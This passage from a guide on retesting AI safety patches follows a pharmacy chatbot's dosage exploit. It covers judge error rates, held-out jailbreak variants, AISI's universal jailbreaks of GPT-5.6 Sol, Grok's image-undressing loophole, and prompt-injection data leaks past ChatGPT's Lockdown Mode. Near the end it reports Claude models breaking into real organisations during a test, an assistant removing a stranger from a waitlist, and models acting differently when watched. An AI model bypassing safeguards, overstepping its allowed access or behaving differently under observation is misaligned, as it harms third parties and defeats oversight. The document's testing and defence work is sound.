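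About 128 of 10,000 attempts would be real successes, and the judge would catch 103 of them. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,872 failed attempts, adding 197 false alarms, so almost two thirds of the 300 successes it reported would be mistakes.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on the judge's specificity, which the developer has to estimate from answers that people have labelled. At a specificity of 97%, the same 3% would correspond to a true rate of zero, and at 99%, to 2.5%. The interval should therefore include the uncertainty in the specificity estimate. If the chain had measured its judge on 100 successes and 100 failures and then scored 1,000 replies, the formula from Lee and colleagues would give an interval from zero to about 4.6%.

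Even when the judge reports no successes, the upper limit on the exploit's success rate needs adjusting for successes the judge may have missed. If the judge detects only 80% of real successes, 300 attempts with no reported success support a limit of about 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8) instead of 1%.

### How good are real judges?

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 2,080 replies to eight automated judges. The replies came from two attacks on two older Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to one of the attacks and counted 48 successes (4.6%). The study gives misses and false alarms for four of the judges, from which their sensitivity and specificity follow:

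| Judge | Reported success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.5% | 85% | 97.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 94% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 56% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 27% | 95.5% |

OpenAI Moderation's reported rate is the closest to the human figure of 4.6% because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other replies. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a judge works. The figures depend on one person's labels, and the researchers don't treat them as absolute truth.

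Some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. Some judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others require content that could plausibly hurt someone. Wan and colleagues found no definition of harmfulness in 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one judge rated the replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% if only 5s did.

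*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the flag for only 1,437. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

The gap between the two studies is probably largely due to which replies they used. All eight judges in Wan and colleagues' comparison rejected 918 of the 1,040 labelled replies, so most were easy to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out replies that its first judge hadn't counted as successes, which removed most plain refusals. Its result therefore doesn't mean that a judge would be wrong about half of all replies in a normal test, and it can't show how many real successes the first judge missed. It is another reason to have a person check reported successes.

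Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the dosage exploit is completely closed and the judge's specificity is 98%. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A tester who stops at the first reported success would probably conclude that the exploit still works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each case instead of stopping at the first.

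Asking the same judge again hardly helps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Using several different judges isn't reliable either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where nearly all the judges agreed with one another but disagreed with people.

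### When two attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it equally well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how published comparisons violate both conditions.

In one published comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, while an older attack succeeded on 31% with a single attempt at each. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so we can't tell from these success rates which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made its replies unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study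 of the same requests had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A high success rate on such requests reveals little about safety.

Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Wan and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). Human labels showed no clear difference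 between the two.

The correction formula can make this worse if a developer measures the judge's error rates on one system and applies them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions, using judges to decide whether two models' answers were right. On biology questions, the formula's divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error. In one comparison, using the same measured error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

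The pharmacy's paired test avoids unequal attempts because the base model and the assistant each received the same 200 prompts once. Their replies may still differ in ways that affect the judge's accuracy. For example, the assistant quotes leaflets, so the judge might mistake a correctly quoted maximum dose for a dangerous recommendation. The pharmacist who checks the assistant's replies should therefore also label a sample of the base model's replies, so that the chain can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

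## Does a fix hold when someone tries a different wording or another way in?

No matter how many attempts fail, a developer learns only about the kinds of prompt the testers sent. A patch is usually based on a few reported examples, and it may block all of them but not the rest of the exploit family. If the pharmacy chain set its input filter to block one exact sentence, a customer who changed two words, even by accident, would get through.

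Testers check how broadly a patch works by using held-out variants, which are changed versions of the exploit that the patch's developers did not see. They also have to retry the exploit at every entry point.

### Writing variants that the patch's makers never see

Once the makers have seen a variant, they can write a rule that blocks it, so it no longer tests whether the patch would stop anything new. They can also fit a filter to variants they haven't read, by trying ten versions of the filter and keeping the one that scores best. This happened with the tiered Jev filter, whose advantage disappeared on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to choose its settings. The makers should therefore get a score only when they have finished the patch.

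Someone outside the team that built the patch should write the variants. This could be a colleague who works on another product, an outside red team or, for the dosage exploit, a pharmacist who knows how customers describe their pain. The writers need the rule, the definition of success and the reported examples. They should write before they learn how the patch works, so that they neither aim at its gaps nor avoid them. If they use a language model, it should not be one that the patch team used to produce training examples, because the two sets of prompts may then be too similar.

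Some variants are much further from the original than others. A new medicine in the same framing is a small change, while a new framing with the same goal is a large one. Testers should keep these groups separate and report a result for each. Shuffling all the prompts together and hiding half isn't enough, because the half that the makers see will include near copies of the hidden prompts.

In the pharmacy's paired test, the input filter stopped 31 of the 80 cases that worked on the base model and let 49 through. Suppose the chain now retrains the filter on those 80 cases. Meanwhile, a tester outside the team prepares two more groups of 80 cases, all of which also work on the base model, and runs all three groups through the old filter and the new one. The results are invented:

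| Group of 80 cases | Passed the old filter | Passed the retrained filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases used for retraining | 49 | 3 | 94% |
| The same framing with new medicines and customers | 50 | 6 | 88% |
| New framings | 52 | 41 | 21% |

The old filter let through about the same number from each group, so the new framings weren't much harder to detect before the retraining. The retrained filter recognises one framing, whatever the medicine, but has hardly improved on other ways of asking for the same thing. A chain that tested only the first group would have found a 94% reduction and missed how little the filter had improved on the rest.

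The 80 results in the last group aren't independent. Suppose the tester wrote 16 new framings, applied each to five medicines, and found that the 41 cases came from nine of the framings. It would be more accurate to report nine out of 16 framings, or 56%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 77%. Even the lower end is far too high when the failure is a dangerous dose. The tester also has to run the 41 cases through the whole product and repeat the harmless twins.

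Once the patch's developers study those nine framings in order to block them, the framings are no longer a held-out test. The chain can still use them to check that later changes don't bring the exploit back, but it needs new variants to test the next patch.

A fixed set of prompts also can't imitate an attacker who adjusts to the patched assistant's replies. The chain could give a skilled tester a set number of hours with the assistant and record how long the first successful attack takes.

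### One reported example and a thousand imitations

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how far a patch reaches. It starts from the view that no defence stops every jailbreak, and proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole family of each after seeing a few examples.

The researchers used six published jailbreak strategies against three models (GPT-4o and two smaller open ones), each behind a Llama Guard 2 input filter. They started with as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the style of the example but changing the harmful goal. The researchers built five defences from these imitations and a collection of harmless queries. In one of the simpler defences, a model wrote text patterns that matched the jailbreaks, and the software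 blocked any prompt that fitted a pattern. The strongest defence fine-tuned the filter.

Peng and colleagues then tested the defence against new harmful requests that used the same strategies, and against an altered form of each strategy that was new to the defence. Fine-tuned on one example of each strategy, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% in the first test and 93.6% in the second. Attackers therefore kept about 0.4% of their original success rate with the familiar strategies and 6.4%, or 16 times as much, with the altered ones.

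The text patterns also cut the attack success rate more than fifteenfold on familiar strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered forms, as one would expect of a defence that matches wording.

Most of the fine-tuned filter's success came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it on the reported examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. A developer with a single report of an exploit should therefore generate many variations on it before training a filter.

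The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries after fine-tuning than before. Those queries came from a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with inappropriate content removed, so they probably included few questions like the harmless pharmacy questions that resemble harmful ones. The filter was also trained on queries from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues think partly explains the good result.

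The 93.6% probably also overstates the protection against real attackers. The researchers prepared one altered form of each strategy in advance, and nobody adjusted an attack to the new filter. They acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it. The method also depends on noticing successful jailbreaks soon after they happen, so some attacks will succeed first. The researchers say rapid response may be inadequate on its own where a single answer can cause substantial harm. The dosage exploit is such a case, because the first customer given a wrong dose may take it.

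### Known attacks and stronger ones on newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives newer figures, comparing several generations of models on two sets of prompt injections. The first set contains known attacks that reach the model through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services. The second contains stronger versions, aimed at web search and the model's use of other software. A score of 1 is perfect.

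| Model | Known attacks | Stronger versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.2 had a nearly perfect score on the known attacks but scored only 0.568 on the stronger versions. The gap has since narrowed a great deal, so OpenAI's improvements weren't limited to memorising old attacks. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, has a perfect score on the known attacks and still falls short on the stronger ones.

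The second set differs from the first in the tools it targets as well as in the strength of the attacks, and OpenAI was testing its own models, so this isn't a clean test with held-out variants. In August 2026, OpenAI added tests by GPT-Red, a model it trained to keep inventing new attack strategies. That is closer to an attacker who adapts, although OpenAI still builds both the attacker and the defence.

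OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had an outside tester, in July 2026 with several layers of protection against misuse for hacking. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, separate programs monitor its internal activity and can interrupt an answer, and other software scans certain conversations. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. It promised to reproduce, mitigate and retest any reported jailbreak.

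The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards before launch. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of the system card by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found them in every round of testing, sometimes within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, so a test of single replies would have missed part of the danger. Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks AISI had reported.

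If OpenAI made those repairs between rounds, AISI got past a newly patched system each time, which would suggest that the patches stopped the reported attacks but not variations on them. If OpenAI made them all at the end, the rounds are weaker evidence about how well the patches work. Either way, a successful attack on the full set of safeguards means that both the model's own refusals and the layers around it failed. AISI doesn't appear to have published a retest of the repaired system, so the claim that the reported attacks no longer work rests on OpenAI's own checks. The Decoder reported that AISI also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5.

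### Grok on X and Grok elsewhere

A person can also get round a fix by using the same wording through another entry point. In January 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok, xAI's AI system, to make women and children in photographs appear undressed. Grok could create images in replies on X, in its chatbot and in a standalone app.

The first restriction on Grok's image generation covered only some of the ways to reach it. By 9 January, Grok was telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images, but the standalone app still let people create them without one, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced further restrictions to prevent Grok from undressing real people in images, Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

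Guardian reporters then tried the separate Grok Imagine app and found that it still responded to requests to remove women's clothes, according to the British broadcaster LBC. In a think tank's mid-January analysis, the overwhelming majority of the images and videos that users made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. The analysis doesn't show how often Grok refused requests or whether the people shown had consented.

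Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most direct retest. After X announced its curbs, nine reporters gave Grok prompts, and in some they stated that the person in the picture did not consent. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualised images, but that the chatbot still produced them on request.

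Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary of the coverage, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in a first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in a second (67%). With so few prompts, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, which suggests that refusing them was technically possible. The summary also reports that the news site MediaNama saw Grok's account on X still undressing women in images, with restrictions that varied from one paid account to another.

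Reuters had no comparable results from before the curbs, so its figures can't show whether the chatbot improved, but they do show that it still didn't behave as promised. The reporters didn't need to disguise their requests, since they stated the problem in the prompt. The results are consistent with a model that could still produce the images and controls that covered one entry point much better than another. Nobody outside xAI can confirm this by testing the image model alone. In terms of the four states of an exploit, X had partly blocked this one at its public account and left it open in the chatbot.

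ChatGPT had a similar gap in 2023. Researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a flaw that could leak conversation details to an outside address, and OpenAI eventually added a check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*, the check was only partly effective in the desktop version and was apparently missing from the iPhone app. The check ran on the user's device, so each version of ChatGPT needed its own copy. A check on OpenAI's servers might have covered them all.

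The pharmacy chain should therefore repeat its held-out variants at each entry point after a patch, and find out where the patch actually runs.

### Lockdown Mode and the software around the model

A developer can also limit the harm from an exploit without stopping the exploit. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) explains that the setting disables certain tools and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that an attacker who plants instructions in a document can't use those tools to send private data out. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June.

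Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode as blocking the last stage of a prompt injection attack, in which the data leaves. OpenAI did not claim that it stops prompt injections from reaching the model or influencing its answers. The setting also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a customer who relied on it had to treat Codex as a separate entry point.

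Later in 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point tested ChatGPT with the setting switched on and found that an attacker could still get sensitive data out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* traces the flaw to the part of the application that displays content to the user. Check Point thought attackers might also have used it to steal passwords or deliver malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

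The base model's weakness matters here because a planted instruction could start such an attack. But the data could leave, despite the promise that it wouldn't, because of a flaw in ordinary software, and a better trained model wouldn't have fixed that flaw. The repair left the model as open to planted instructions as before, so another mistake in the surrounding software could expose the same weakness again.

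### The teddy bear that returned to the shops

Kumma, a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot from the Singapore company FoloToy, did better when its critics tested it again. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published Murray, Cross and colleagues' *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, for which its testers had talked to the bear. AFP's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that the bear had held sexually explicit conversations and given instructions on where to find knives.

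OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. By 28 November, about two weeks after the report, the bear was on sale again. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it had carried out a safety audit, tightened its rules on content and topics, and added safeguards in the cloud service that controls its toys.

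PIRG tested the bear again in December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the bear no longer taught children how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. FoloToy quotes PIRG's description of the bear as "better behaved". PIRG had already raised these topics, so the results alone would show only that FoloToy had dealt with the reported examples.

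A year later, PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report and found improvements in Kumma, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. But in CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, a PIRG associate says all seven toys gave some information about where to find potentially dangerous household objects. If Kumma was one of the seven, as ConsumerAffairs' account implies, the bear still showed a milder form of one of the behaviors that led to its withdrawal.

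The original fault lay mainly in the restrictions FoloToy had put around the model. A general chatbot for adults may discuss sex or say where people keep knives, so a toymaker has to add the restrictions a child needs. It's less clear which change produced the improvement. FoloToy credits its new safeguards, but it may have changed the base model at the same time, since its access to OpenAI was suspended and it says its toys don't depend on any single company's model.

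Two other toys in the 2026 tests show that a retest can miss a failure if it ends too soon. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, PIRG's R.J. Cross says that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda began by treating the tester as a child but lost this context as the conversation went on. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the panda's after 30 to 40. Both eventually talked about sex.

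The panda also remembered earlier conversations, and switching it off and on did not restore its safeguards. A child could therefore use the toy after an adult's or older sibling's conversations had weakened those safeguards. For products with memory, testers need some held-out cases that start with a long conversation history and others that start with none. The pharmacy's assistant would need both kinds if the chain let it remember past customers' questions.

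### The objection that these cases were chosen because they failed

Journalists retested Grok because it was already a scandal, and a security company gets attention for breaking Lockdown Mode but would get little for trying and failing. Patches that worked without attracting attention are missing from the record, so nobody can use these cases to estimate what share of fixes fail or to conclude that most do.

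The objection is weaker when the cases are used to identify causes. One confirmed example shows that a company can restrict a public account but leave its chatbot open, or that a flaw in display software can defeat a limit on tools. A developer can check its own product for both mistakes without knowing how common they are.

Some of the evidence also comes from testers who didn't select which failures to report. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that testers eventually broke every system they tried. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but more capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed, and the strongest safeguards required longer and more sophisticated attacks. If every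 system breaks, selective reporting can't explain the failures. But these testers were specialists looking for a method that works on many requests, which is a much harder test than most patches will face. A patch that holds for seven hours against them would probably stop nearly every pharmacy customer who rewords a question.

News reports identify three toys that PIRG tested in both 2025 and 2026. Kumma and the Miko 3 robot improved, and Miko's maker now lets parents switch the chatbot off. The Alilo bunny failed again, though it isn't clear that its maker had tried to fix it. These results are more encouraging than the headlines, but three toys are too few to estimate a general rate, and an improvement is a weaker result than a closed exploit.

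A fair estimate of how often patches hold would require listing them before anyone knew how they performed, then retesting each one. No such list seems to exist for AI products in general. A developer can record every patch it releases for its own product and test each one with held-out variants, even if nobody has complained about it.

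## What has to be checked on the live service after release?

A product can pass every test in a private copy and still give dangerous answers to real customers, because the live service may differ from the copy at release, and both the developer and the model's host can change it afterwards.

### How the live service can differ from the test copy

Suppose the pharmacy chain has patched its assistant, and the private copy now stops the dosage exploit in every case. Several differences could still let the exploit work on the live service:

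| Difference | How the exploit could work again | What the chain can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The copy runs a dated version, but the live service uses a name that the host points to newer ones | Compare the model names in both configurations |
| Filter setting | Someone loosened the live dose check after complaints about refusals | Compare the filter settings automatically |
| Region | Servers in one region still run the old system prompt | Run some cases in every region |
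| Account type | Customers who log in get their order records added to the conversation, and guests don't | Test an account of each type |
| Conversation history | The test cases start with an empty conversation, but a customer may have been chatting for half an hour | Start some cases after a long, harmless conversation |
| Fallback model | The software switches to a cheaper model when the main one is overloaded | Test the fallback model separately |
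| Saved answers | The service reuses an answer that it stored before the patch | Delete the stored answers after every patch |

A fallback model is easy to miss because it may answer only a few customers at busy times. Suppose the exploit never works on the main model but works 20% of the time on the fallback, which handles 2% of requests. The overall success rate is 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.4%. If 300 attempts are spread over normal traffic, they have a 30% chance of all failing (0.996^300). If they are made at night, when the fallback is idle, all 300 will fail. Sending attempts straight to the fallback works much better, since just ten have an 89% chance of at least one success.

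### Changes that should trigger a new test

A regression test is a test that a developer repeats after a change to make sure that what worked before still works. For the assistant, this means rerunning the exploit cases and their harmless twins after any of these changes:

- a new base model, model version or model setting
- an edit to the system prompt, even one that only affects its tone
- a change to a filter's model, rules or threshold
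- new leaflets, or a change in how the software searches them
- a new tool or permission, or a memory of earlier conversations
- a new entry point, region or type of account
- a notice from the host, or evidence that the host has changed something without notice
- a report of a new exploit.

How much the chain retests can depend on what changed. It can rerun only the cases for one medicine when a drug maker revises that medicine's leaflet, but it has to repeat the whole paired test when the base model changes.

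Changes to documents need careful checking. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant that cites rulings that no longer apply, because a faulty update has filled its document index with outdated case law. A similar fault at the pharmacy could bring back an old leaflet, which might state a higher maximum dose than the current one. The output filter wouldn't catch the mistake, because it compares the answer with the same old leaflet. The chain should therefore record the version and date of every leaflet and compare them with a separate list.

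A live service can also change without a planned release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Grok on X ran with altered system prompts three times that year, which xAI blamed on rogue employees and a bad update. Customers of either company would have seen no change in the model's name.

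### How much a fixed version name guarantees

Using a model's dated name prevents silent changes only until the host retires that version. The chain should put the shutdown date in its calendar and start testing the successor when the notice arrives, because the successor may need a new patch.

Some hosts also keep a model's name but change the model behind it. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many weights. Together AI announced the change in its public changelog, but a developer who didn't read that could easily have missed it.

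To find out how common such changes are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. The table shows four of the ten hosts:

| Host | Models checked | Total time observed, in years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft's Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
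| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| All ten hosts | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

The ten hosts together averaged a little under one suspected change per model per year. OpenAI had none in 6.9 years of observation, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out changes. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year, or roughly one change every two years. One of the changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a developer can't assume that a model is equally stable on every host.

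Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. The researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Still, 34 of the 37 changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, so an open model rented from a host may be less stable than a downloaded copy.

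### Comparing replies from two dates

A developer can look for silent changes by comparing the model's replies over time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early statistical test for this. The developer sends the same prompts on two dates and collects several replies to each. Software then compares replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If the model hasn't changed, a reply from March should resemble a reply from June about as closely as two March replies resemble each other. The test combines three averages:

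difference = similarity within March + similarity within June − 2 × similarity between March and June

Suppose two March replies match at 30% of positions on average, two June replies at 32%, and a March and a June reply at 25%. The difference is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. To see whether chance could explain it, the software repeatedly splits all the replies into two random groups and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference of 0.12 or more, the model has probably changed.

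Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save memory. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, its median power (the probability of detecting a real change) was 77.4%, though it was much less likely to detect the smallest loss of precision. It also had more than a 50% chance of detecting one round of fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so a developer doesn't have to guess which subject a change will affect.

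*Model Equality Testing* compared 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Eleven differed, some as much as a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's versions failed every test, while Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, who co-wrote it, is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers didn't share the results with any host before publication. The data come from summer 2024, so they are weak evidence about these hosts today.

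### Cheaper checks that can run every hour

Running the test by Gao and colleagues every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's price, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Their own method costs $0.14 a year. It sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one piece of text in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely pieces. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages before and after a suspected change. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main drawback is that only 23% of the models Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, returned these probabilities.

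Chauvin and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2026 study. Their method looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes produces one word and sometimes the other. After even a slight change to the model, usually only one of the words appears. Each check sends five such prompts three times each, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's price.

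The researchers checked 53 hosted models once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, including the one Together AI had announced. They had chosen mostly cheap models, so this rate may not apply to the largest hosts. In a separate search, they couldn't find a suitable prompt for about a fifth of 131 models. Two models failed because the host hid their reasoning, including the first word.

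### Partial swaps and ordinary adjustments

A host might send only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test to detect this. The test calculates how improbable each reply is under the model the customer is paying for, allows for the host's randomness setting, and counts the replies that are still far too improbable.

The researchers allowed for adjustments that honest hosts make, such as adding a default system prompt. With this allowance and 200 requests, two older tests never detected a swap that affected 10% of requests. One was an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues. The other compares each reply with about 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. The new test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and never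 in one. Its false-alarm rate on 26 honest services was at most 6.9%. The new test needs the model's weights, so the chain couldn't use it on a closed model.

The chain should also prefer a more sensitive check than an auditor who suspects a host of fraud would use, and accept some false alarms, because even an honest adjustment could bring the dosage exploit back. The auditor wants to ignore such adjustments. For example, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a replaced model 78% of the time but a small change in the randomness setting only 8% of the time.

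None of these methods tests the exploit. A detected change may have no effect on doses, and the exploit may return without a detectable change in ordinary replies. For instance, if the host loosened a filter for medical questions, the reply to the letter "x" would probably stay the same. The chain therefore needs both a cheap check for changes and regular attempts at the exploit.

### Testing the live service without harming customers

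The few cases that run on the live service should come from test accounts with invented orders, as in the private copy. The chain should mark these accounts in its database so that staff can exclude the tests from sales figures and medical records. The mark shouldn't appear in the model's input, because a capable AI system might notice that someone is testing it and behave differently, as Lu and Bengio (2026) warn in *AI Safety*.

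The order system must refuse real purchases, cancellations and prescription changes from these accounts, whatever the assistant requests. An instruction to the model isn't enough. Lu and Bengio describe security tests in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines online, and the models broke into three real organisations. One older model continued even after recognising that its target was probably real.

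Lu and Bengio also retell an Australian news story about a man who asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system didn't check who owned a place, so it removed the person at the front of the list. He asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. Before any live test, the chain should therefore confirm that its order system rejects requests about other people's orders and that staff can reverse a mistake.

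A new version should go to a small share of customers first, to limit the harm if it fails. In an earlier example, 5,000 customers a month worded their questions the way the dosage exploit requires. If 5% of customers get the new version for a week, it will receive about 58 such questions. At a 1% failure rate, it would give about 0.6 dangerous answers on average, compared with about 12 if every customer had it. But at that rate there is also a 56% chance of no dangerous answers during the week, so a week without one is only weak evidence that the version is safe.

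The chain should write rules for when to withdraw the new version before the release, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running. For example, the chain could withdraw it after a single answer that a pharmacist confirms is dangerous. If an answer is only suspected of being dangerous, the assistant could refer all dose questions to a pharmacist until someone has checked that answer.

To go back to the previous version, the chain needs a saved copy of the whole configuration: the model name, system prompt, filters, leaflets and permissions. Even with that copy, the host may have shut down the old model, or the old version may still have an exploit that the new one patches. The chain therefore needs a third option that doesn't depend on either version, such as a switch that stops the assistant from answering any question about doses.

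### Staying within the host's rules

Repeated attempts to get a forbidden answer resemble an attack and may trigger the host's abuse controls. If the host suspends the live assistant's account, every customer loses the service. This is a real commercial risk, since OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after its teddy bear gave inappropriate answers.

Microsoft offers its own red-teaming service, so at least one host accepts such tests in principle. But permission to use a host's tool doesn't automatically cover other attacks on the same platform. Before each round of testing, the chain should read the current terms for its account. If they don't clearly allow the test, it should ask the host for written permission, stating the dates, accounts, number of requests and kind of content.

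Most tests can run under a separate account, but the live tests have to use the same account and settings as the assistant. The chain shouldn't ask the host to exempt these tests from its filters, because the results would no longer apply to customers.

Abuse controls can also distort the results. Suppose the host starts blocking the test account after 50 of 200 cases. The remaining 150 will all fail, and a tester could mistake those failures for proof that the patch works. The software should record account blocks, rate limits and error messages separately from refusals, and those cases need to be rerun. A few harmless questions between the exploit cases help to reveal a block, because the assistant would stop answering those too.

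### What monitoring real conversations adds

Zhang and colleagues argue that red teaming will always lag behind new attacks because it happens at intervals and relies on attacks people have already imagined. They want developers to treat security failures as a normal part of running an AI product and to monitor the whole system continuously.

For each kind of threat, they list what a developer should log. The most useful records for the dosage exploit would be:

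- the versions of the model, system prompt and filters
- which leaflets the software retrieved, and whether their text has changed
- each tool call, with the details the model supplied
- each filter's verdict, and the answer before and after filtering
- repeated rewordings of a question that the assistant has refused.

A user who keeps rewording a request may be trying out jailbreaks. In a pharmacy, the user may also be a customer in severe pain, who needs a pharmacist's help whether or not the assistant grants the request.

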